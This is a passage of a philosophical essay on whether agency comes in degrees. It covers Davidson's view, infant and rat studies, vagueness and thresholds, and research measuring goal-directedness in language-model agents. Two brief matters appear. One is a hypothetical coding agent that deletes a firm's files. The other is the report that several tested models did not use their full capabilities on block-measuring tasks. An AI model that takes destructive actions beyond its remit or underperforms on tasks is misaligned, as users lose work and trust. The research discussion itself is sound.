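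This approach is useful after an accident, but it fits the two-year-old badly. Her father may think she threw a cup on purpose without holding her responsible for breaking it. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon had himself described an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and had linked responsibility to moral action in particular. Under that distinction, the child can act before she is responsible for her actions.

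This view also risks being circular. People often decide whether to hold someone responsible by first finding out whether they acted. If being an agent just is being responsible, the firm cannot use the coding agent's agency as evidence that the coding agent is responsible for the deletion. Tollon could reply that the firm should look directly at facts such as who had control and who could have foreseen the result. But then those facts establish who is responsible, and calling something an agent only restates that conclusion.

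### Relative and arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but an answer can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary. Asking whether a coding agent acts may therefore be worthwhile, as long as the frame is specified. For example, a passenger who walks forwards at 5 kilometres an hour in a train moving at 100 has a speed of 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Neither is her one true speed, but she could be wrong about either, and someone beside the track has good reason to care about the second.

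Some descriptions are also better than others. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a chess game while seeing only which column each piece is in. A bishop's move then looks the same as a rook's move along a row, and captures seem to happen at random. Once the observer can see the rows too, the game becomes intelligible. The column-only description is true, but it is a poor choice for understanding chess.

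The purpose of a question can guide the choice of frame. A regulator deciding how closely to supervise a coding agent needs a frame that includes its serious errors, while a court needs one that includes what people could have foreseen. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power, the standard behind Dennett's intentional stance, might be a principle for choosing frames. Any such principle would make the choice less arbitrary than they claim.

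But a method for stating levels of abstraction does not determine which level is right. Floridi and Sanders used these levels to extend moral agency to machines, while *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

Frame-dependence is also different from ambiguity. Facal describes agency as plural and context-dependent, and reports a tension between how computer scientists and philosophers use the word. Some of that tension may come from using one word for two things, as when "bank" means a riverside or a business. With Menace, by contrast, the definition of an agent stayed the same, but whether it counted as one still changed with the frame.

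A defender of frames can also avoid the endless regress of observers that Barandiaran and colleagues warned about, because facts relative to a frame hold even if nobody adopts that frame. A comet has a speed relative to Jupiter even if nobody measures it. Dennett's patterns likewise exist whether or not anyone finds a short description of them.

Searle would still reject this approach. If intentional action requires intrinsic intentionality, then the conditions proposed by Floridi and Sanders omit an essential requirement at every level of abstraction. The example of Menace does not refute this objection, because it shows only that their definition cannot be applied until someone chooses the observables, and Searle uses a different definition.

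### Whether the view favours degree or kind

Frame-dependence by itself favours neither a difference in kind nor one in degree. Floridi and Sanders's conditions are either met or not met at each level of abstraction. Abel and colleagues also start from an all-or-nothing definition, though they leave room for a graded one. Dennett's account of patterns has both a threshold and degrees, because a description must be more efficient than listing the data in full, but it can be slightly or enormously more efficient.

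The view does conflict with any claim that is supposed to hold however one describes a system, including both a radical difference in kind and a single absolute scale of agency. If people agreed on a set of reasonable frames, they could still call a system an agent without qualification if it was one in every frame, and a non-agent if it was one in none. Menace would fall between the two if the set included both levels described above. It would be an intermediate case, even though each frame gave only a yes or a no, because the frames disagreed about it and not because it had a moderate amount of agency.

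The results would depend on which frames people allowed. If they allowed one that described every brain cell, the adult might become an intermediate case too. A Davidsonian would allow only frames that include reasons and beliefs, while Barandiaran and colleagues would insist on frames that include how a system keeps itself going. They would disagree about which frames to use because they disagree about what agency is.

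## Whether gradual development rules out a sharp distinction

Strasser and Wilby argue against Davidson's view that a creature has either a whole network of beliefs or no beliefs at all. Every adult was once a newborn, and humans descend from animals that had no language. If Davidson is right, a whole network of beliefs must have appeared all at once, both in each person's development and in human evolution. Strasser and Wilby call this a "sudden saltation", or leap, and find it implausible. They think both changes were much more gradual and happened at least partly through learning.

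The leap would be especially strange in evolution. A mother with no beliefs would have had a child who grew up to have thousands. By Davidson's standard, that child would also have needed someone to talk to, so at least two such children would have had to appear together.

The argument depends on an empirical claim, that development involved no leap, and a logical claim, that an all-or-nothing distinction requires one. Research on animals and infants is relevant only to the empirical claim.

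### Goals in rats and infants

The devaluation experiments that Dung cites go back to 1981, when the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what they did. The experimenters then put each rat off one kind by injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after it had eaten those pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no food for it, those that had been put off the earned pellets pressed less than those that had been put off the free ones.

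Both groups had been made ill by a food, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. Pressing the lever produced nothing during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that it led to something unpleasant. They seem to have combined two things they had learned at different times, that the lever produces this food and that this food is bad. This is a modest version of the belief about the means and attitude towards the end that Davidson required for an action.

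Adams found in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less once they disliked the food, while rats that had made 500 carried on much as before. Pressing a lever can therefore be goal-directed early in training and habitual later. This contrast is close to the traditional one between action and mere behaviour, but both sides occur in an animal without language. A Davidsonian can reply that two connected states are far less than a network of beliefs, and that the experiment doesn't show that the rat understands error.

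*From Thought to Language to Thought* (Rakoczy, 2010) describes how human infants acquire such abilities one at a time. At about eight months, they start to search for a toy that has disappeared behind a screen. Around the same age, they remove obstacles, try another method if one fails, and look pleased or frustrated at the result. At about 18 months, they can find a toy that an adult has hidden in a small container and then moved in and out of two larger ones. If the toy is not in the first container they check, they search the others, as if they had worked out that it must be in one of them. Cats, dogs and monkeys also search behind screens, and great apes can solve the container problem too.

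Infants can tell means from ends in other people's behaviour too. Rakoczy describes a study in which an adult switched on a light with her head. Infants who copied her used their hands if hers had been occupied. They used their heads if her hands had been free, apparently because they took the odd method to be part of what she was trying to do.

Rakoczy complains that Davidson's view offers only two ways to describe what an infant does. Either she responds to the world as iron responds to damp air, by rusting, or she has the full linguistic thought of an adult. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who rejects the ordinary practice of explaining what infants and animals do by what they want. Davidson's example of the heat-seeking missile shows that this practice can mislead us. But unlike the missile, an infant changes her method when it fails and shows frustration when she doesn't get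 what she wanted.

These achievements come months apart, which is evidence that the abilities do not all appear at once. Each ability could still develop suddenly.

Strasser and Wilby also cite a study of cooperation by Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Michael Tomasello (2006). Children aged 18 to 24 months and three young chimpanzees each did four activities with an adult human partner. In one, the partners had to pull both ends of a tube at once to get something out, and in another they bounced a ball on a small trampoline. At a set point the adult stopped taking part. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to rejoin, for example by pointing or speaking, but no chimpanzee did. The chimpanzees also took no interest in the activities that were only games.

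The children's behaviour supports Strasser and Wilby, because toddlers seemed to treat the activity as shared well before they could meet Davidson's conditions. The comparison with chimpanzees supports them less. Warneken and colleagues took it as evidence of a uniquely human form of cooperation. The experiment can't establish that, because it tested only three chimpanzees, and with a partner of another species, but it also provides little evidence of a smooth progression from apes to children.

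### Minimal theory of mind

An infant who understood that someone else was mistaken would be a direct counterexample to Davidson's view, because she would have the concept of error before she had much language. But an infant might predict what a mistaken person will do without having that concept. Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly described such an ability in 2013 and called it minimal theory of mind, after "theory of mind", psychologists' name for the ability to work out what others think and want.

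According to Longin's summary of the principles, an infant with this ability can identify the goal of a movement. She treats people as unable to act on a thing they have not encountered, and whether they have encountered it depends on factors such as distance, lighting and which way they are facing. She keeps track of where each person last encountered each thing, which Butterfill and Apperly call registration, and expects people to act as if the things were still there.

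*a* will look for *o* at *R*(*a*, *o*), the place where *a* last encountered *o*

Suppose Anna puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and her brother moves it to a box. *R*(Anna, toy) is still the basket, so the infant expects Anna to look there. The infant predicts correctly without attributing any beliefs to Anna. The infant does not need to decide whether Anna thinks of the toy as a toy, or what else Anna believes about baskets.

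The rule fails when someone is mistaken about what a thing is rather than where it is. For example, Lois Lane has just seen Clark Kent at his desk and does not know that he is Superman. An infant who used only registration would expect her to look for Superman at the desk. Experimenters can use such cases to distinguish registration from an understanding of belief.

Registration matters to the dispute with Davidson because it relates a person to an object and a place. It guides predictions in new situations, so it is more than a reflex, but it does not require the rich network of beliefs that Davidson considered necessary for any thought.

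### Infant false-belief studies and their replication

In spoken tests, most children cannot say where a mistaken person will look for an object until they are about four. From 2005, studies that measured where infants look suggested that much younger children can anticipate this. In an influential 2007 study by Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra, two-year-olds watched films in which a puppet hid a ball in one of two boxes while a woman looked on. She then turned away, and the puppet removed the ball. When she turned back, 17 of 20 children looked first at the window she would reach through if she thought the ball was still where she had last seen it.

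Later attempts to repeat such results have often failed. In a 2018 survey of 65 published and unpublished studies, described in Zimmer's doctoral thesis, failed and partial replications together outnumbered successful ones. The closest repetition of the puppet experiment was *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021). Hernik, Kampis and colleagues (2022) report in the project's archive entry that two of the original authors took part and that the team tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months with the original films. They concluded that the films do not reliably lead children to predict what the woman will do, and so cannot show whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs. They made no claim about whether infants have a theory of mind.

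In a large study of young children, Kaltefleiter (2022) found that the children looked at the correct place more often than chance in one version of the false-belief film and less often than chance in the other. In one version of the original films, the woman expects the ball to be in the box that last held it, and in the other she expects it to be in the box that held it earlier. A child who ignored the woman and always looked at the box that last held the ball would succeed in the first version and fail in the second.

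ManyBabies 2, an international consortium whose members include researchers from both the original studies and the failed replications, began by testing a simpler ability, whether people expect someone who knows where an object is to behave differently from someone who does not. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

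All participants watched an animated bear chase a mouse. The mouse ran through a forked tunnel, hid in a box near one exit and then moved to a box near the other. In one version the bear saw the mouse move, and in the other the bear was away and saw neither hiding place. The bear then entered the tunnel, the picture froze for four seconds, and the researchers recorded which exit people watched. The estimates in Zimmer's thesis imply the following shares of looking time for the exit nearest the mouse, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

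| | Bear knew where the mouse was | Bear did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults behaved as the researchers had predicted, except that they expected an ignorant bear to go to the wrong exit. The researchers had predicted that they would have no expectation in that case. Toddlers did the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Their looking times were about 21 times as probable if the bear's knowledge affected them as if it did not, but the evidence from their first looks was weak.

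Schuwerk and colleagues leave open the possibility that toddlers can tell knowledge from ignorance. While the mouse was moving, adults glanced between it and the bear nearly twice as often as toddlers did, so toddlers may have missed what the bear saw. Or they may have expected the mouse to give the bear a hint so that the game could go on, which would mean they understood more than the test was meant to measure. The researchers call both explanations speculation.

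Other methods still give positive results. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports that toddlers judge characters by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location kept the characters from producing a good outcome. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such collaborations and finds that some results in infant research replicate well and others do not. It adds that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limits of the methods.

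After the failed replications, nobody can cite the anticipatory-looking studies as direct evidence against Davidson that infants have the concept of error. The failures weaken the argument about the leap much less, because that argument depends on there being creatures partway to adult thought, and infants may be partway without understanding anyone's beliefs. Some of the new evidence even supports that argument. In a pilot study with the bear and the mouse, 68 per cent of toddlers' first looks went to the exit where the bear was about to appear, compared with 69 per cent for adults. Toddlers therefore reliably expect others to pursue goals, whether or not they keep track of what others know.

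It is still hard to show that any individual child changes gradually. When Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined the results of many spoken false-belief tests in 2001, they found that the proportion of correct answers rose steadily with age, from about 20% at two and a half to 50% at a little over three and a half. But suppose that 100 children each switched from always failing to always passing on a different day. The group's average would rise by one percentage point at a time, so a graph of it would look smooth even though every child had changed abruptly. To see how an individual changes, researchers have to test the same child many times, using a test reliable enough that changes in the score reflect changes in the child.

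### The case for a real gap

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, however great, is one of degree and not of kind. In their 2008 reply, *Darwin's Mistake*, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli accept that humans evolved from other animals but deny that human and animal minds are therefore continuous. In their view, animals respond flexibly to what they perceive, but only humans reinterpret it in terms of abstract relations, such as analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D".

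One of their examples is the relation of sameness. Pigeons can learn to peck one button when 16 pictures on a screen are all the same and another when they are all different. The pigeons might be using the concept of sameness, or they might be responding to how varied the screen is. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is calculated from the proportion of pictures of each type.

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

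The entropy of a screen is 0 for 16 identical pictures, 4 for 16 different ones, and 1 for two different ones. A screen with two different pictures is therefore much closer in entropy to the "same" screens the birds have learned, and pigeons trained on 16 pictures do tend to treat it as "same". Someone with the concept of difference would see that two different pictures are as different as any others.

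If Penn and colleagues are right, human and animal minds differ in kind, but not in the way Davidson's view requires. They credit animals with representations of the world and sophisticated learning, so the difference they describe is between two kinds of thinker, and rats could still act. Rakoczy also finds both continuity and difference. He thinks infants and apes share an understanding of objects and goals, but only humans form shared intentions, and language then transforms thinking.

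A gap between living species is also poor evidence of a leap. The human and chimpanzee lines separated millions of years ago, and the intermediate forms on the human line are all extinct. Humans and chimpanzees may be like the surviving chihuahua and Great Dane in Economos's example.

### Davidson on half-formed thought

In *The Emergence of Thought*, Davidson agreed that in both evolution and childhood a stage without thought comes before a stage with it, and he did not claim that the change happens overnight. But he wrote that we lack "a satisfactory vocabulary for describing the intermediate steps". As quoted in the lecture slides *Davidson's Challenge*, he said we have many ways to describe mindless nature and another way to describe thought and intentional action, but none for what lies in between. He thought this problem might be impossible to overcome.

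Davidson's claim that we lack words for the stages between mindlessness and thought can be read in two ways. Perhaps the stages exist and we have not yet found the words. His view would then imply no leap, but it would also be a weaker objection to the gradual conception, because the all-or-nothing division would come from our vocabulary. Or perhaps there could be no such words, because saying what a half-formed mind is thinking already credits it with a whole network of beliefs. A scientist who writes that a dog half-believes the cat is in the oak, for example, still credits the dog with the concept of an oak.

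Registration is a promising answer to the stronger reading. A psychologist can say that the infant treats Anna as having registered the toy in the basket, and can test that claim, without deciding how the infant or Anna thinks of toys. The description is neither purely mechanical nor a report of a belief. Davidson could reply that it is just a complicated account of how the infant responds, and that nothing in it counts as thought. He would then have to explain why a missing vocabulary was ever the problem, since we can already describe complicated responses.

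Pérez, in *Is Thought Without Language Possible?*, argues that Davidson's idea of thought suits questions about knowledge but not the question of how thought emerged. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* argues that Davidson's points about concepts and networks show that animals have only simple thoughts, not that they have none. Both proposals keep part of Davidson's account of adult thought but drop the claim that nothing simpler could count as thought. That is a reasonable response to the infant research, even though some replications have failed.

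### Vague boundaries

Even if both histories were perfectly smooth, a sharp-looking distinction could still hold. The reason is an ancient puzzle about heaps of sand, which also applies to children. Let *A*(*n*) mean that a person is an agent *n* days after birth, and suppose, as Davidson does, that a newborn is not an agent.

Not-*A*(0)

For every *n*, if not-*A*(*n*), then not-*A*(*n* + 1)

Therefore, not-*A*(6,575)

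If a fertilised egg is not an agent and nobody becomes an agent overnight, then reasoning forward day by day leads to the conclusion that an 18-year-old is not an agent, which is false. Reasoning backward from an adult in the same way would prove that a newborn baby is an agent, and so is a fertilised egg. Since the same steps lead to opposite conclusions, the lack of a sudden change from one day to the next does not show that the beginning and the end are the same, just as the gradual loss of hair does not show that a full head of hair is the same as a bald one.

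Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Timothy Williamson thinks that there is a last day on which the child is not an agent, but that nobody can know which day it is. Kit Fine's account allows many acceptable places to draw the line. All of them make the newborn a non-agent and the adult an agent, so it is true that the newborn is not an agent and that the adult is, but the claim that a two-year-old is an agent may be neither true nor false. Others hold that truth comes in degrees, so that the truth of *A*(*n*) rises from 0 to 1 and each step of the argument loses a little truth. Only this last view resembles a gradual conception of agency, and the fact that children develop gradually is no reason to prefer it to the others.

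But it matters how wide the border is and what it contains. Dusk lasts about an hour, and not much depends on whether we call it day or night. The border Davidson needs covers several years of every childhood and perhaps millions of years of evolution. Children also gain distinct abilities at different stages within it. They search for hidden objects at eight months, reason about containers at 18 months and talk about what others think a few years later. A theory that calls this entire period a borderline case is consistent, but it gives psychologists no way to describe the creatures they study. This is a better objection to Davidson than the argument about the leap.

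### Thresholds

A dichotomist may prefer to say that there is a real dividing line and that gradual change can carry a creature across it. Nuclear chain reactions work like this. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split further atoms. If each neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, then after *n* generations there are on average *k*ⁿ times as many neutrons as at the start.

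*N*<sub>*n*</sub> = *N*<sub>0</sub> × *k*<sup>*n*</sup>

In a nuclear chain reaction, *k* is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons and *k* is 0.99, only about 43 remain after 1,000 generations, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.01, there are about 21 billion, and the number is growing fast. An engineer can raise *k* gradually, but a reactor with *k* just below 1 still behaves very differently from one with *k* just above 1.

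If beliefs support one another, thought might develop gradually and still produce a sharp difference. A child with a few words may need a great deal of help to learn the next one, while a child with enough words can use what she knows to learn more by herself. Her knowledge might then grow rapidly after a long period of small gains, without any sudden jump. So the logical claim in Strasser and Wilby's argument is false as it stands, because an all-or-nothing difference does not require a sudden change in whatever produces it.

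Physicists can say what *k* measures and why 1 is the critical value, and a defender of the threshold needs a similar account of thought. Davidson gave reasons for thinking that beliefs depend on one another, but he did not identify a quantity that grows or a value at which thought begins. Without them, a threshold is possible, but there is little evidence for it.

A threshold of this kind would make the difference between agents and other things superficial in Adler's sense, because an underlying continuum would explain it. Gradual development is therefore harder to reconcile with the view that the difference is radical. That view requires something beyond the gradual changes in brain and behaviour, such as an immaterial soul, to appear at some stage. Gradual development does not refute this, but it leaves little for the extra thing to explain.

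### Range properties

A distinction can also be all-or-nothing if it ignores differences above a minimum. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called a property defined this way a range property, and his example was being inside a circle. A point with coordinates *x* and *y* is inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin if *x*² + *y*² < 1, and all such points are equally inside it, whatever their distance from the center.

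*x*<sup>2</sup> + *y*<sup>2</sup> < 1

The points (0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0) are at different distances from the center of the unit circle, but they are equally inside it. Rawls thought the capacity for a sense of justice works this way. People have more or less of it, but everyone who has the minimum is owed justice equally.

All points inside a circle are equally inside it, however close they are to the edge, and agency could work the same way. A ten-year-old and a surgeon differ enormously in knowledge, foresight and self-control, but both could be agents without qualification. This proposal needs a reason why the boundary matters more than distances on either side of it, since two points just either side of the edge are much closer to each other than the inner one is to a point near the centre. Rawls had such a reason in the case of justice. He held that those who can give justice are owed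 it, and that a greater capacity for it entitles no one to greater protection.

A Davidsonian can also give a reason, which is that a desire and a belief either explain why someone moved or do not. A child who reaches for a cup because she wants juice acts just as much as a surgeon who reaches for a scalpel. On this account, being an action is all-or-nothing, while the range of things a creature can do intentionally varies greatly. Much of what the gradual conception says about capacities would then be true, and so would the dichotomist's claim about single actions. Gradualists and dichotomists would still disagree about whether the infant or the rat has any desires and beliefs, and the idea of a range property does not help settle that.

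### From animals to machines

Even if Strasser and Wilby are right that agency in living things increases by small steps, from infants to adults and from early animals to humans, we can't yet conclude anything about machines. The argument works because each series ends with an undisputed agent, the adult human, and an unbroken line of growth or descent connects the adult to everything earlier. A coding agent has no such connection to adult humans.

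One could arrange machines in a series from the thermostat through the chess program to the coding agent, with steps as small as anyone likes. But the series does not end with an undisputed agent, so the small steps would be equally good evidence that none of the machines acts. The training of a language model is also gradual, since developers adjust its parameters by small amounts many times, but this does not show whether the finished model is an agent.

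Strasser and Wilby point out that sceptics question whether infants can recognise minds in others, but question whether machines have minds of their own. Experiments with toddlers address only the doubt about infants, so Strasser and Wilby add multiple realisation as a separate premise to include machines.

Even this premise needs to be more specific. Someone who wants to extend the argument to machines must name the capacity that gives an infant or a rat a degree of agency, such as using what it has learned about the effects of its actions to get what it currently wants, and then show that this capacity is enough for some agency whatever a system is made of and however it came to exist. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject this for any system that does not sustain itself, and Searle would reject it for a computer that merely runs a program. Davidson would not object to silicon, but he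 would deny that the rat's capacity is enough for agency.

Finally, they have to show that a particular machine has the capacity and does not merely produce the same behaviour in some other way. The research on toddlers shows how hard that can be. Schuwerk and colleagues used the same films and the same measure with hundreds of participants, but they still had to consider that a look at the tunnel might mean something different in an adult than in a two-year-old. A coding agent differs from adults and toddlers far more than they differ from each other, so a test validated on people or rats may measure something else in a machine.

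## What tests of current AI systems show about their goals

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a rock blocking a pipe to explain why a test for goals has to look at more than results. A rock of exactly the right size can block the pipe as well as a valve can, but it isn't trying to stop the water, and it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

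### Changing the effects of an action

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. A mouse that chooses right may get there and find the cheese, or slip left and find it there.

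Chance of cheese after choosing right = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left gives the remaining 0.30. If an experimenter lowers *q* to 0.1, the two chances swap. A mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left once it learns of the change, which may take many trials. If a mouse has learned of the change and still chooses right, it has some other goal or none.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the modification, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They reason similarly about programs that learn by reinforcement. Training adapts such a program to the effects of its actions, but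 its policy usually stays fixed afterwards, so the training process passes the test and the finished program generally does not.

A language model's parameters also stay fixed after training, yet the coding agent seems to pass the test. If a note in the files said that the delete command now only moves files to an archive, the agent would probably look for another way to remove them. One could call this a new policy or the old policy applied to a longer text. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Anyone applying the test must first label some variables as "mechanisms", meaning the background rules of the situation, and whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on those labels.

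In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn the yes-or-no test into a graded one. They ask how a system produces actions, how well it represents the effects of those actions, and how it adapts when the effects change. They exclude the thermostat because it can't adapt. They rate a language model equal to an advanced robotic gripper on the first question but below it on the other two. The gripper represents how its grip moves an object and updates its parameters after a failure, while the language model has only correlations between prompts and responses and adapts only to its current context. This ranking applies to a language model on its own, whereas a coding agent that edits a file and runs the tests can observe what its changes do.

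### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues score how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. They start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of the system's behavior. The first assumes the system pursues a goal *U* with some degree of reliability and otherwise assumes as little as possible. The second assumes the system chooses at random.

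MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub> Σ (log<sub>2</sub> π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) − log<sub>2</sub>(1/*n*))

Here π is the system's actual policy, and π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the goal-based prediction gives action *a* in situation *s*. There are *n* possible actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E<sub>π</sub> is an average over what the system does. β represents reliability, so when it is 0 the predicted choices are random, and higher values favour the actions that serve the goal best. The score uses the β that gives the best predictions.

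Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction then also gives the mouse an 80% chance of going towards the cheese.

0.8 log<sub>2</sub> 0.8 + 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2 − log<sub>2</sub>(1/2) = −0.72 + 1 = 0.28 bits

MacDermott and colleagues report this result as 0.19 because they use natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28, since assuming it wants to avoid cheese predicts its behaviour equally well.

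The score measures how much evidence the behaviour provides for a goal, and success at an easy task provides little. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area on a small grid from one square to as many as four and calculated scores for programs that behaved optimally. The scores for the real goal fell as the target grew, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. But when the researchers searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the scores stayed high, because the programs always went to the nearest target squares, as if only those squares mattered. Someone who saw only the behaviour would have inferred a narrower goal than the real one.

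The two tests give different results for the thermostat. If it always switches correctly, the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts every decision, and the thermostat scores the full 1 bit each time. It can score this high because the test covers only the conditions that actually occur. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating the score under altered conditions might help. If half of the thermostat's decisions involved a heater that cooled the room, and the prediction took this into account, the thermostat would serve the goal only half the time and would score 0.

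The choice of goal also needs limits. If a system's goal could be to do exactly what it does, every system with fixed responses would get the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. The goal has to concern something beyond that text, such as whether the tests pass.

### Stored values and plans

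Two programs can behave identically until a reward loses its value. Suppose both have learned to open a chest containing a coin worth 10 points. The first program stores only a value for opening the chest, *Q* = 10. The second stores two facts, that opening the chest produces a coin and that a coin is worth 10 points. Then the rules change, and both programs lose 5 points when they pick up a coin somewhere else.

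The second program, a planner, combines its model of the chest with the new value of a coin, calculates that opening the chest would lose 5 points, and leaves it shut. The first program still stores a value of 10 for opening the chest, so it opens the chest. After each attempt, it moves that value a tenth of the way towards the result.

*Q* ← *Q* + 0.1 × (−5 − *Q*)

The value falls to 8.5, then to 7.15, and drops below zero only after the eleventh attempt. If developers had frozen the program after training, it would keep opening the chest forever.

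Experimenters used the same contrast to separate goal-directed rats from habitual ones. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the planner, unlike the frozen program, adapts its policy to the change. Before the rules changed, both programs opened the chest every time, so they would have had the same MEG score. A high score on a familiar task therefore can't show that a system represents an outcome and acts to bring it about.

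### Goals given in a prompt

A low score can also be misleading, because a system may pursue a goal as well as it can and still fail. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate goal-directedness from ability by measuring how fully a model uses its capabilities.

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (possible performance − random performance)

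"Possible performance" is what the system would achieve if it made full use of its capabilities. Suppose the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time has poor eyesight and can't do better. Its goal-directedness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5), or 1. If it could reach the cheese 95% of the time, its goal-directedness would be (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5), or about 0.67. MEG gives 0.28 bits in both cases.

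In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with simulated blocks. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of the three, four or five blocks available. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%. A model could measure as often as it liked, and averaging four measurements would halve the error. To find out what each model was capable of, the researchers also gave it the separate subtask of estimating one block's height. They ran each task and subtask 30 times per model for each number of blocks.

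Other tasks required a model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Some also required it to build the towers while the simulation sometimes replaced its action with a random one or inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

Most models did not make full use of their capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a note that it should probably measure each block several times, but it went ahead after measuring each block once. Its measurements of two blocks, 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, differed by much less than the likely error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the tests measured a fairly stable property of each model. Telling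 Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but it still did not make full use of its capabilities.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the models' apparent laziness may come from being trained to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Careful measurement could conflict with that training, much as an animal's search for food conflicts with its need to save energy. The experiment measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers have since released much stronger models, and these results may not apply to them.

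Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, ten times on each of 300 mazes, which were 7 to 15 squares wide. The model received a text map of the whole maze and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. It chose the best step less often in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was probably responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

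In another maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. This is a little like the program that keeps opening the chest, although nobody had trained the model to collect keys in these mazes. It may have learned from text that keys are usually worth having. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so the key distracted the model but did not replace its goal.

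### Evidence from inside the model

These results don't establish whether the model represented the goal at all. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour alone can't establish agency. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and two systems that behave alike may work quite differently. They propose that an agent must at least be able to change, through its own activity, the rules it uses to process information. A simple thermostat can't do this, nor can a system that remembers past inputs but always combines them the same way.

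It is unclear whether a language model meets this condition. Its parameters don't change during a task, but how it processes a new word depends on all the earlier text. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame, yet to apply their condition they would have to decide which of these facts describes the model's rules.

Arghal and colleagues looked for the goal in the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. They trained probes, which are small separate programs that estimate a particular fact from the activations, such as where the goal square is. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The activations contained more about the layout and later steps before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next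 step afterwards. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the recovered maps, so a move that looks like a mistake may make sense if the model's map is wrong.

These findings make the model look more like the planner than like the program with one stored value. But probes can find information that a network doesn't use, just as a forester can work out a tree's age from its rings even though the tree doesn't use that information. The evidence would be stronger if changing the internal map changed the model's moves to match. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier research on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, which found that the model's representation of the board affected its output.

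### Preferences that nobody assigned

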